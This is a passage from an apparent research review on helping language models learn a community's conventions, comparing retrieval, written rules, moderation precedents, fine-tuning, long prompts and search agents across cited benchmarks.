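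Over the whole benchmark, including the questions with a false premise, GPT-5's correct answers fell from 82.7 per cent when the search succeeded to 55.4 per cent when it failed. Most of the difference was refusals, and wrong answers rose only from 15.5 to 18.1 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini's wrong answers rose more, from 26.3 to 35.3 per cent. Do and colleagues conclude that improving the retriever would now raise accuracy more cheaply than using a stronger answering model. Their figures support this, although questions where the search fails may also be harder to answer.

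Retrieving more passages does not reliably help. Do and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more documents, and both models produced more right answers and more wrong ones because they refused less often. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that distracting passages can cause a wrong answer even when correct passages come before them. In some cases, several correct passages together led to a wrong answer.

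Retrieved passages can also make a model less likely to recognise false premises in a question. GPT-4.1 mini recognised 10 per cent of them without retrieval and only 1.5 per cent with it. GPT-5 improved from 24 to 50.5 per cent, so a stronger model can use the same documents to check what the question assumes.

### Separating a missing fact from a missing convention

If missing facts cause the failures, a model that already knows every relevant fact needs no retrieval, but if the cause is unfamiliarity with the group's conventions, that model still needs to see how the group works. The two kinds of help are easy to confuse in practice, because a past entry about Kestrel would show the house style and also reveal that Kestrel handles payments.

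An experiment can separate them by supplying each kind of help with and without the other. For the Kestrel change, the passage would state what Kestrel does but not mention the release words. The examples would be the five entries from Pierhead's records, none of which mentions Kestrel. Invented outputs show what the four prompts might produce:

| Help in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Increase Kestrel timeout to 30 seconds |
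| Passage | Allow more time for card payments |
| Examples | kestrel: requests stopped after ten seconds; safe |
| Passage and examples | payments: slow card payments failed; watch |

Here the model needs both the passage and the examples to produce the right release word, so either one could look nearly useless when added to an empty prompt. Adding the passage to a prompt that already has the examples measures the effect of the missing fact, and adding the examples to a prompt that already has the passage measures the effect of the convention.

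The experimenter should choose the passage by hand, so that search errors do not count against the facts account. Adding an unrelated passage of the same length would show whether extra text alone changes the output. It would also help to ask the model beforehand, in several wordings, what each component does, and to report results separately for the changes it already understands. For those changes, such as the rounding of child fares, the facts account predicts almost no gain from documentation. Any gain from examples would have to come from something else, most likely the group's conventions.

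## Whether a community is better captured by its rules or its past decisions

Pierhead's money rule fits in one sentence, and its maintainers would agree on how to apply it in most cases. Online communities' norms are harder to capture because many are unwritten, and two groups with the same rule, such as "Be civil", may interpret it differently. Most of the research concerns Reddit, a site divided into thousands of communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Each subreddit has moderators who publish rules and remove posts and comments that break them. A model can learn what a subreddit allows from its rules, its moderators' past decisions, or both.

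### The case for written rules

Written rules take up little space in a prompt. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, collected the rules that apply to comments in 95 subreddits and found 562, or about six each. A user whose comment has been removed can read the rules and dispute the decision, and moderators who change their minds can edit a rule without waiting for new decisions to accumulate. Rules are fairly stable, though *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) tracks changes in the mix of subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023.

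Some evidence suggests that rules help even when a model also learns from past decisions. For *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on posts from 20 subreddits about fashion and gaming. Their version with rules did better than four earlier methods on every measure. However, they pooled the rules of ten subreddits at a time and reduced them to six or eight topics, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a single community's own rules.

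Kumar and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 could moderate subreddits from their rules alone. They gave it each subreddit's description and rules, then asked whether it would remove each of 1,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, half of which moderators had removed. In the median subreddit, the model matched the moderators on 63.7 per cent of comments, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Moderators had removed 83 per cent of the comments it flagged (precision), but it flagged only 39.8 per cent of the comments they had removed (recall). Accuracy ranged from 81.5 per cent on r/movies to 38.5 per cent on r/askscience, where judging a comment often takes outside knowledge.

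Across all subreddits, 86.9 per cent of the model's errors were comments that moderators had removed but the model would have kept. Two researchers read the 244 errors from r/worldnews. About half of the missed comments contained a personal attack, which the written rules covered, so unwritten norms do not explain all the misses. The researchers agreed with the model's decision on 48 per cent of the comments that it had flagged but moderators had left up.

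Kumar and colleagues then ran the model on new comments from 62 subreddits in late 2023. Recall averaged 29 per cent and precision fell to 6.2 per cent, mostly because removals are rare. If moderators remove 200 of 10,000 comments, which is about the average rate, the model finds 58 of them. Based on the median scores in the first test, it would also wrongly flag about 8 per cent of the acceptable comments, or 784, so only 7 per cent of its flags would be right. Some of the false alarms in the study were probably comments that no moderator had seen. When Kumar and colleagues retested the model on replies it had misjudged, this time including the comment being answered, it corrected 35 per cent of its errors, mostly false alarms.

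GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and the rules in the first test were apparently those in force years after the comments. But the problem is still not easy for newer models. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites scores for GPT-5.2 on PluRule, a set of paired Reddit comments. Each pair comes from the same discussion, and one comment broke a named rule while the other counts as acceptable. The model must name the broken rule or answer that there was none. Always answering "none" scores 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 per cent from the comment alone and 57.7 per cent with the most useful context. The task is stricter than Kumar and colleagues' because flagging a comment under the wrong rule counts as an error.

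Results are better on a platform with detailed written policies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network. They scored them by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Models flagged far too many posts when given only a definition of each kind of violation. Adding rules on scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Bluesky's categories, such as nudity and threats, are widely understood, which probably makes its rules easier to apply than a subreddit's. The wording of the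 prompt may also matter less than it used to. *The Gray Area* (2026), which asks models to approve or remove comments under a subreddit's rules, reports that larger models were less sensitive to it.

### What a record of removals reveals

A removal shows how moderators apply a rule, and sometimes reveals a norm that no rule mentions. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover these hidden criteria. The researchers started from the same collection as Kumar and colleagues, about 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits, and added comments that had stayed up. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, usually on more than 10,000 comments.

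During training, the program cuts each comment at random into a run of words, *t*<sub>1</sub>, and the remainder, *t*<sub>2</sub>. The classifier *s* gives each part one score for removal and one for staying up, and the program adds the two parts' scores:

$$\hat y=\text{softmax}\big(s(t_1)+s(t_2)\big)$$

Softmax turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. Since either part may be only a few words long, the classifier learns to score short phrases. After training, Kim and colleagues could therefore enter a phrase on its own and read off how strongly it pointed to removal in that subreddit. Some of their scores:

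| Phrase | r/politics | r/history | r/Games | Average over subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| do you speak english | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Trump | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Tesla | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The first two phrases scored high in r/politics because users there wrote them to accuse each other of being Russian agents, which someone reading only the rules would be unlikely to guess. In r/Games, the names of some games and companies scored high, and Kim and colleagues found that moderators had often removed comments criticising game companies. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" were associated with removal, probably because a rule bars separate threads about a user's own team.

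To check that such patterns predict real decisions, they compared several models on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits:

| Model | What it knew about the subreddit | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Its past removals | 0.81 |
| BERT | Nothing specific, only pooled removals from 60 subreddits | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | Its name and rules | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | Its name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT | Nothing | 0.56 |

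The community's name alone raised ChatGPT's score by 14 points, so the model evidently recognised many of these large communities from its training. The rules added nothing on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that most violations are things like insults and spam, which the model already classes as unacceptable, and that the rules often don't include the criteria for the rest. The comparison slightly disadvantages the rules, because the prompt with the rules asked whether a comment was prohibited, while the other asked whether it would be deleted.

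Rules did help in some of the more unusual communities. They raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 on r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 on r/Games. The classifiers trained on removals reached 0.82 and 0.85 on the same two subreddits, but they had thousands of decisions to learn from, and a prompt usually holds only a handful.

### Choosing precedents by how a group judged them

If only a few past decisions fit in the prompt, the retriever's choice matters a great deal. A retriever that searches by similarity finds precedents on the same subject, but the group may have been divided over them or may not have cared. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also uses the group's own judgements to choose precedents. The paper applies this method to how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, not to removing comments.

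The method starts with a set of scenarios, each containing a user's question *x* and five kinds of response *y*: a refusal, a brief factual answer, a detailed factual answer, a survey of perspectives, and an opinion. Members of each group rate how appropriate each response is, from 1 to 5. Person *p*'s rating is *r<sub>p</sub>*(*x*, *y*).

The researchers compute two numbers for each stored question and group. Stability measures agreement among members. For each response, it is the variance of the members' ratings with a minus sign, averaged over the responses. Contrast measures how much members care which response they get. For each member, it is the variance of that person's ratings across the responses, averaged over the members. Invented ratings from two members show the difference:

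| Stored question | Ratings of the refusal | Ratings of the opinion | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 and 5 | 5 and 1 | −4 | 4 |

If all three are equally similar to the new question, A is the best precedent. Members agree about B but have no preference, and they have strong but conflicting preferences about C.

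The retriever then ranks each stored question *x*′ by a combined distance from the new question *x*, where smaller is better:

$$\bar d(x,x')=w_d\,d(x,x')+w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x')+w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x')+c$$

Here *d* is the ordinary distance between embeddings. The weights *w* and the constant *c* come from a linear regression for each group. It fits the combined distance to the actual mismatch between the group's ratings for the two questions:

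$$L=\sqrt{\sum_y\big(r(x,y)-r(x',y)\big)^2}$$

A precedent ranks highly if questions with comparable levels of similarity, stability and contrast have tended to predict what the group wants. Finally, the prompt includes each retrieved question with the group's most and least preferred responses.

The 544 people who rated the scenarios belonged to four groups of Americans: religious and non-religious Republicans, and religious and non-religious Democrats. With the new ranking, the average mismatch fell from 1.60 to 1.42 for GPT-4o's responses, and by a similar amount for responses from Llama 3, a small open model. The mismatch was measured on the same questions used to set the weights, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

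Another 120 people rated finished answers to new questions. GPT-4o's answers scored 0.053 points higher on the five-point scale with SPICA than with retrieval by similarity alone, but the difference was not significant. Non-religious Republicans rated SPICA's answers 0.16 points higher, but this difference was barely significant and was one of several group comparisons.

Both Democratic groups liked answers written with similarity-based retrieval more than answers written without any examples, while both Republican groups liked them less, although each group's examples came from its own ratings. With SPICA, all four groups slightly preferred the answers with examples. The ranking may not explain all of this difference, because the similarity-based prompts showed only the preferred response. When Chen and colleagues merged everyone into a single group, their measures added little. That fits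 the theory, since a mixed population has fewer strong shared norms, but a subreddit may have either fewer or more of them than a demographic group.

### Inconsistent moderators, loud majorities and changing norms

Past decisions include the moderators' mistakes and prejudices. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 comments that mentioned "mod", short for moderator, without criticism. Sixteen of their 60 classifiers flagged every one. In 16 per cent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90 per cent of the comments in the dataset that contained the word. The dataset exaggerates the rate because half of its comments were removals. If moderators actually remove about 5 per cent of comments, 90 per cent in the dataset corresponds to roughly 32 per cent on the site, which is still high. A model that copied these decisions would remove neutral questions about moderation.

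Majumdar and colleagues judged 16 per cent of a sample of moderated Bluesky posts to be harmless, and found violations in 35 per cent of the unmoderated posts that most resembled moderated ones. A model given Bluesky's decisions as precedents would learn both kinds of mistake.

A store can also over-represent a community's most visible members. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that retrieves posts and comments and writes a single answer from them. They submitted 10,000 questions, based on real posts in 20 advice communities, three times each. The median comment the system used had a higher vote score than 91 per cent of the other comments in the same discussion, compared with 45 per cent for the median unused comment. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 per cent of all comments in the discussions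 but only 0.53 per cent of those used.

Retrieval also favoured larger communities. For questions from the ten smaller communities, about two-thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger communities, and only 15.7 per cent came from the community where the question arose. Better matches do not explain this. For 79 per cent of a sample of 589 questions, no retrieved post was closer to the question than the original post. A moderation tool with such a retriever would apply other groups' norms. The same problem lowered accuracy when Zhu and colleagues added strangers' ratings to a personal store.

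Personal testimony fared worst, because comments with more first-person experience were less likely to be selected and the summary then removed most of what was left. First-person singular words fell from 3.3 per cent of the quoted comments to 0.06 per cent of the answers. A large fall was inevitable, since a summariser can't write "I" about someone else's illness. But personal pronouns of all kinds also fell, from 9.5 to 3.8 per cent, so a reader may no longer be able to tell one person's experience from general advice. Putting the original comments into the prompt avoids the loss caused by summarising, but doesn't correct the bias in which comments the retriever finds.

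General systems do not replace a community's own store. Goyal and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, first with web search available and then with search required. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit, and official and medical sites were much more common.

Norms also change. Kim and colleagues' scores for "Trump" come from 2016 and early 2017, when many subreddits were removing comments about him, and may be a poor guide to the same subreddits today. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that models reflect past language and its context, while moderation depends on how people use words now. This objection also applies to rules, because a model's training affects how it interprets them. Updating a model can change decisions under identical rules. In Kumar and colleagues' test, median recall fell from 63 per cent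 with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent with the June version.

### Keeping precedents open to challenge

People can dispute precedents as readily as rules if the system shows which precedents it used. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) points out that they could then argue that the present case is different or that the earlier decision was wrong. This works well against a single bad precedent, but less well against a bias spread over thousands of decisions that each look defensible alone. Kim and colleagues' phrase table suits that problem better because it shows the pattern directly.

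Other proposals combine rules and past decisions. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) uses past decisions where the written guidance is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. A person or a model finds possibly relevant cases, selects the real precedents and then makes a judgement. *CHAIRO* (2026) retrieves similar cases and has a second model work out the rule behind them. Moderators could in principle read and correct that rule.

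*ComRAG* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for technical question forums whose stored answers are ageing and uneven in quality. It keeps good and bad past answers apart. It reuses a good answer if the new question is nearly identical and treats it as a reference if the question is only similar. Otherwise it turns to documentation, with bad answers as warnings. When two stored questions nearly match, the system keeps the one with the higher-scoring answer. This handles poor answers better than changing norms, because a decision that scored well under an old norm would stay in the store unless someone scored it again. A store of moderation decisions would also need dates and a way to retire precedents when the rule behind them changes.

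SPICA's stability measure could filter out decisions that moderators disagree on, but it requires several judgements of each case, and an ordinary moderation log usually records just one.

### A fair test of rules, cases and both

A fair test would give the same model the same comments and the same possible answers under four conditions: with rules, with precedents, with both and with neither. The precedents would predate the test comments, and the rules would be those in force when the moderators made their decisions. A baseline with randomly chosen precedents would show whether it matters that the precedents are similar to the test comment.

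Majumdar and colleagues compared rules and precedents as alternatives. On the random sample of Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with its best set of examples, effectively a tie because the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts. The two scores were also within a point or so of each other on the other posts, but the examples, which included images, made the prompts considerably more expensive. Other models varied more, and most open ones did better with the policy.

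The best examples were typical violations of each kind. Posts similar to the one under review worked much worse as examples because they led models to flag too many posts. A likely reason is that the retriever searched only moderated posts, so the model saw even a harmless post alongside violations that resembled it. Mazzoni and Failla used text versions of the same posts but let the retriever return both safe and unsafe ones, and similar precedents improved the results. They also used a different model and took the precedents' labels from the benchmark's annotators.

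Mazzoni and Failla come closest to the full test. They studied Jev and Laya, two "System One" models, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of generating text. The precedents were the five most similar past cases, which for Reddit came from the same subreddit. The table shows how often Jev gave exactly the right answer, either the correct rule or "no rules broken".

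| In the prompt | Rules offered as answers | Six large subreddits (%) | PluRule test set (%) | Facebook hate-speech policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | All | 52.7 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| Rules and precedents | All | 65.1 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Precedents | Only those in the precedents | 72.5 | 58.3 | 50.9 |
| Rules and precedents | Only those in the precedents | 71.1 | 58.2 | 50.8 |

Adding precedents to the rules raised Jev's score by 5 to 22 points, but adding the text of the rules to the precedents did not raise it. Even the names of the Facebook policies were unnecessary, since Jev scored 52.5 per cent from precedents alone when arbitrary codes replaced the names. Laya did much worse overall, and precedents changed its scores by −1, +1 and +9 points.

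The two lower rows are not directly comparable with the two upper ones, because a shorter list of answers is an advantage in itself. On the PluRule test set, the shorter list led Jev to answer "no rules broken" much more often, which raises the score when half the comments are acceptable. Jev named the right rule for only 26.5 per cent of violations with precedents alone and the shorter list, compared with 43.9 per cent with both sources and the full list. The comparison does not include precedents alone with the full list, which would settle the matter, or random precedents.

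It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to general models. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 per cent on the PluRule test set without precedents, slightly more than Jev did with the full list and both rules and precedents. A strong general model might gain less from cases because it interprets rules better, or more because it learns better from examples. In the published tests, GPT-5.2 was given the comment and its context but no past decisions.

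The source of the correct answers can also favour either rules or past decisions. PluRule takes its answers from past moderation, so a model that copies the moderators' quirks from precedents scores higher. Majumdar and colleagues' answers came from researchers who applied Bluesky's written categories, which favours the policy. New verdicts from several current moderators of each community would be fairer to both, and would show how often the moderators agree.

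## Whether to retrieve, train, fill the context or let the model search

A retriever usually chooses which of a subreddit's rules and its moderators' past decisions go into a model's prompt. A community can instead train a model on its text, put all the text into every prompt, or give the model tools to search for relevant text.

Retrieval works with any model and keeps prompts short, and Pierhead could add an entry to its store and use it the same day. Knowledge trained into the weights takes up no room in the prompt and doesn't depend on a search finding it. Filling the prompt also avoids the search, and it requires no access to the weights. A model that runs its own searches can try different words if the first search finds nothing useful, which a retriever that runs only once cannot do.

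### How training stores habits and facts

Fine-tuning on a group's text works much as the model's first training did. At each step, the training program moves the weights *θ* slightly in the direction that makes the text's actual tokens more probable:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_t\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ measures, for each weight, how fast the sum would rise if that weight increased.

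This procedure teaches habits well because they recur across examples. Every Pierhead entry ends with a semicolon and one of three words, so all the entries shift the weights in a similar direction. Kestrel's purpose may appear in only one sentence, and showing the model that sentence many times mostly teaches it to repeat the wording. In NovelAPIBench, too, fine-tuning improved a model's habits far more than its knowledge of new functions.

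Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tried to solve this by varying the text. A model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it or linking its facts to related ones. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the researchers train a model on the results. In a second version, the instructions describe the upcoming test, for example a trivia contest, and the model generates likely questions before proposing ways to study.

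The researchers trained the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and tested it on 3,449 obscure questions answerable from Wikipedia and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. Each method of rewriting the documents produced about four billion words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Wikipedia questions | Finance, finding information | Finance, all questions |
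|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Training on the documents themselves | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| No further training, right documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

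On the Wikipedia questions, training with Active Reading worked as well as putting the documents in the prompt. It did much worse on the finance questions, many of which also require reasoning. A larger Llama model answered 90.6 per cent of the Wikipedia questions with the documents in its prompt. Lin and colleagues did not run a retrieval system, but they note that modern ones come close to the results of supplying the right documents. They conclude that "a substantial gap" still separates retrieval from knowledge stored in the weights.

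The methods' texts contained about the same number of the test answers, so coverage does not explain the results. Active Reading's text was much less repetitive, and the researchers suspect this is why it did better. It also took a lot of text. The articles behind the Wikipedia questions make up about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia, so four billion words is roughly half a million words or more per article.

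Adding other material to the training made the model forget. Its accuracy on the original questions fell substantially when the researchers included 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, but recovered after they raised the learning rate and mixed in much more general text. One partly trained model named Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of a 2010 engineering award that he had won in a different year, the kind of error that is hard to spot because it is nearly right. Tang and colleagues add that fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing abilities, and Lin and colleagues mixed general text into all their training to prevent this.

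### A trained memory beside an unchanged model

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, avoid changing the original weights. They train a separate memory of 1.5 billion weights to work alongside Mistral 7B, an open model. For each stretch of Wikipedia text, Mistral makes two sets of predictions, one after reading related passages that BM25 found and one without them. Training adjusts the memory so that the predictions made without passages, plus the memory's correction, come close to those made with them. Once training ends, the system answers questions without searching. For each possible next token, it computes

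$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\gamma s$$

where *z*<sub>base</sub> is the score the original model gives the token before it turns scores into probabilities, *s* is the memory's correction and *γ* sets the correction's strength.

A small *γ* protects answers that the model is confident about. Suppose the model prefers one token and the predictions the memory learned from prefer another, with *m*<sub>B</sub> and *m*<sub>T</sub> as the logarithms of the odds for each preference. If the memory had learned those predictions perfectly, it would overturn the model's choice only when

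$$\gamma\,m_T>(1-\gamma)\,m_B$$

Han and colleagues used a *γ* of 0.3 in their error analysis. At that setting, if the model gives one token 4 times the probability of another, the learned predictions reverse the choice only if they give the second token more than about 25 times the probability of the first.

On 38,627 factual questions, the memory corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.84 percentage points. An earlier kind of memory, trained to imitate a retriever's predictions directly, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. Both gains are small, but putting BM25's passages into the prompt did not help this model much either. It lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 5.4 points on three common question sets and raised it by less than a point on two others. Mistral 7B is an old, small model, and newer ones make much better use of passages.

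Another design stores knowledge in weights but retrieves only some of them for each question. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into nested clusters, with 16 at the top level and 65,536 at the bottom. A cluster can have its own block of weights. For each question, the system picks the nearest of 16 clusters at each of four levels and adds the matching blocks to a small model. Adding such blocks to a model of 1.4 billion weights raised its accuracy in giving the atomic numbers of the elements rarest in its training text from 17 to 83 per cent. A group could in principle train a block on its own documents, attach it to a model and remove it when the documents went out of date.

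### Why owners limit access to the weights

None of these methods works on a black-box model. Active Reading changes the model's weights, and the memory in Han and colleagues' system reads the model's internal state at every token and adjusts scores that a paid service may not expose.

Owners probably withhold a model's weights and detailed internal outputs mainly for commercial reasons. Anyone with the weights could run the model without paying, and the internal outputs would make it easier to imitate. An owner can instead offer training as a service, as Google does, but must then store and run each customer's version. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that running several specialised models may cost more than running one general model with different prompts. Training on customers' data can also undo some of the training that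 makes a model refuse harmful requests, which gives owners another reason for caution.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

A user who cannot change the weights can still put a large part of the training data into the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues tested this with up to about 2,000 examples on five classification tasks, including Banking-77, where the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories such as lost cards and failed payments. Going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points for a version of Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens. They cite Agarwal et al. (2024), who found that Google's Gemini 1.5 also did better with many examples than with a few, in both classification and writing tasks.

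The benefit of choosing similar examples shrank as the number grew. On Banking-77, examples chosen by BM25 beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500. The same change appears in the best accuracy that two versions of Llama 2 reached, one with a short context window and one with a long window:

| Task (number of labels) | 4,000-token window, random (%) | 4,000-token window, retrieved (%) | 80,000-token window, random (%) | 80,000-token window, retrieved (%) |
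|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6) | 82.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU (68) | 76.9 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 (77) | 56.4 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 (151) | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

On four of the five tasks, however, retrieved examples in the short window did at least slightly better than random examples in a window 20 times as long. Each task had only 250 test cases, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that a good retriever can replace most of a very long prompt. The advantage of the long prompt is that it can stay the same for every request, so the service can process it once and reuse the result.

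The model may be doing its own retrieval inside the long prompt. Bertsch and colleagues altered the model so that each example could draw only on nearby examples, while the new input could still draw on all of them. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95 per cent of its usual accuracy on Banking-77. If it worked out a general rule by comparing examples across the whole prompt, the restriction should have reduced accuracy more. The result fits the view that the model copies from the examples most like the new input.

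The order of the examples mattered less in long prompts, except that grouping them by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points when the prompt held 1,169 examples. Pierhead should therefore not group its entries into separate blocks of "safe", "watch" and "hold".

Bertsch and colleagues also compared long prompts with fine-tuning on the same data. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. On most tasks, full fine-tuning on far more examples than a prompt could hold gave the best results. On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither form of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

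More examples are less useful when the model already knows the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model levelled off early on Clinic-150, and part of their improvement came from no longer inventing labels. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples that represented each possible answer did as well as or better than larger sets. By contrast, *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that performance on tasks with open-ended answers tended to keep improving between 4 and 128 random examples. The paper attributes this to longer answers containing more to learn from, which would apply to Pierhead's descriptions more than to a single label.

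Long examples can also sharply reduce accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 68.1 to 26.5 per cent when retrieved examples replaced random ones in one group of settings, where the model already did better by reasoning step by step than by following random examples. The retrieved examples came from difficult problems and were much longer. The paper attributes the drop both to their length and to the way they distracted the model from the problem it had to solve. Adding more text eventually lowered accuracy even when the text was of high quality.

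Pierhead could fit its whole history into one prompt only if the entries were short. At 40 tokens each, 10,000 entries would take 400,000 tokens, which some current models accept. But real code changes often run to hundreds of tokens, and at 500 each the same history would take five million tokens.

### Whole documents and token budgets

Documentation, too, can be included selectively or in full. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared several methods at the same token budgets, with GPT-4o answering the questions in two of three tests. Its simple retriever cut each text into pieces of at most 100 tokens, ranked them by embedding similarity and added the best ones until it reached the budget. It then put the selected pieces back in their original order.

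Restoring the passages to their original order improved accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 184,000 tokens, with a budget of 30,000 tokens, accuracy was 93.1 per cent in the original order and 87.8 per cent in order of similarity. At budgets above 5,000 tokens, the simple retriever also beat two more elaborate systems by 2 to 8 points. One searches a tree of summaries, and the other has the model summarise each page and choose which to reread. Accuracy levelled off above 30,000 tokens and then declined.

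On a separate set of articles, each 2,000 to 8,000 tokens long, supplying the whole article scored 91.2 per cent, better than every kind of retrieval. Laitenberger and colleagues tried whole documents only on this set, so their experiment does not show how GPT-4o would have handled a whole book. It does suggest that selecting passages from a text as short as Pierhead's contributors' guide risks leaving out something useful for little gain. Putting passages back in their original order should help with a guide but hardly with past entries, because one entry does not continue the argument of the one before it.

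A model given the right text may still fail to apply it correctly. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 bodies of new or obscure knowledge, such as the laws and court precedents of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. The prompts averaged 10,400 tokens and contained everything needed for the 1,899 tasks. Ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. A model tested without the text solved fewer than one per cent.

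The models didn't have to search, so these failures come from how they used the text. Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored parts of it. Models averaged 11.8 per cent on the hardest tasks, which required working out a law from data or simulating a system. Inferring a convention from past cases also means finding a pattern in data, although Pierhead's money rule is far simpler than the laws in that benchmark. GPT-5.1 is now old, and its successors would presumably solve more.

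Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* compares ways for newer models to use past experience. It has six series of related tasks. In one, a model fixes 19 reported problems in a single software project. Some systems keep past experience in the prompt, some retrieve it from a memory, and others keep notes. The reward in the table shows where each system scores between a fixed reference system without memory and a high reference score. The gain compares each system with the same system without memory.

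| System | Average reward | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, past experience in the prompt | 0.196 | 0.241 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, a coding agent | 0.185 | 0.241 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.4, past experience in the prompt | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4, memory system that retrieves | 0.148 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5.4, notes | 0.104 | 0.156 |

Keeping the experience in the prompt gave the highest reward with both models. Notes did worse, presumably because a summary loses detail that a later task needs. With GPT-5.4, the retrieving memory improved more over its starting point than the full prompt did, so its lower reward partly reflects a weaker start. The longest series has 120 tasks, so the benchmark provides little evidence about a store of thousands.

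### Agents that run their own searches

In the usual pipeline, a designer decides in advance when the system searches and how much it retrieves. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and makes those decisions itself. It issues a command, reads the output, and then either issues another command or answers.

For the change to Kestrel's time limit, an agent might start by listing every line of Pierhead's documentation that contains "Kestrel". One line mentions card payments, so the agent opens that page and confirms that Kestrel charges passengers. It then searches past entries for "payments:", finds that they end in "watch", and writes its description. A retriever that only compared the code change with stored ones would not search specifically for entries about payments.

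Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, tested agents that search with ordinary file commands. The agents mainly used grep, which lists the lines that match a word or pattern, and commands that find files or show part of one. They used no embeddings or index, so new and edited files were searchable immediately.

The best-matched comparison used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with about 100,000 documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0 per cent correctly with file commands and 69.0 per cent with a strong dense retriever, at a lower total cost with file commands. The agent with file commands alone was right on 176 questions that the agent with the retriever got wrong, and the reverse was true of 76. For 59 of those 176 questions, the retriever had found every relevant document, and for another 83 it had found some. Li and colleagues therefore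 attribute most of the advantage to closer inspection of the documents.

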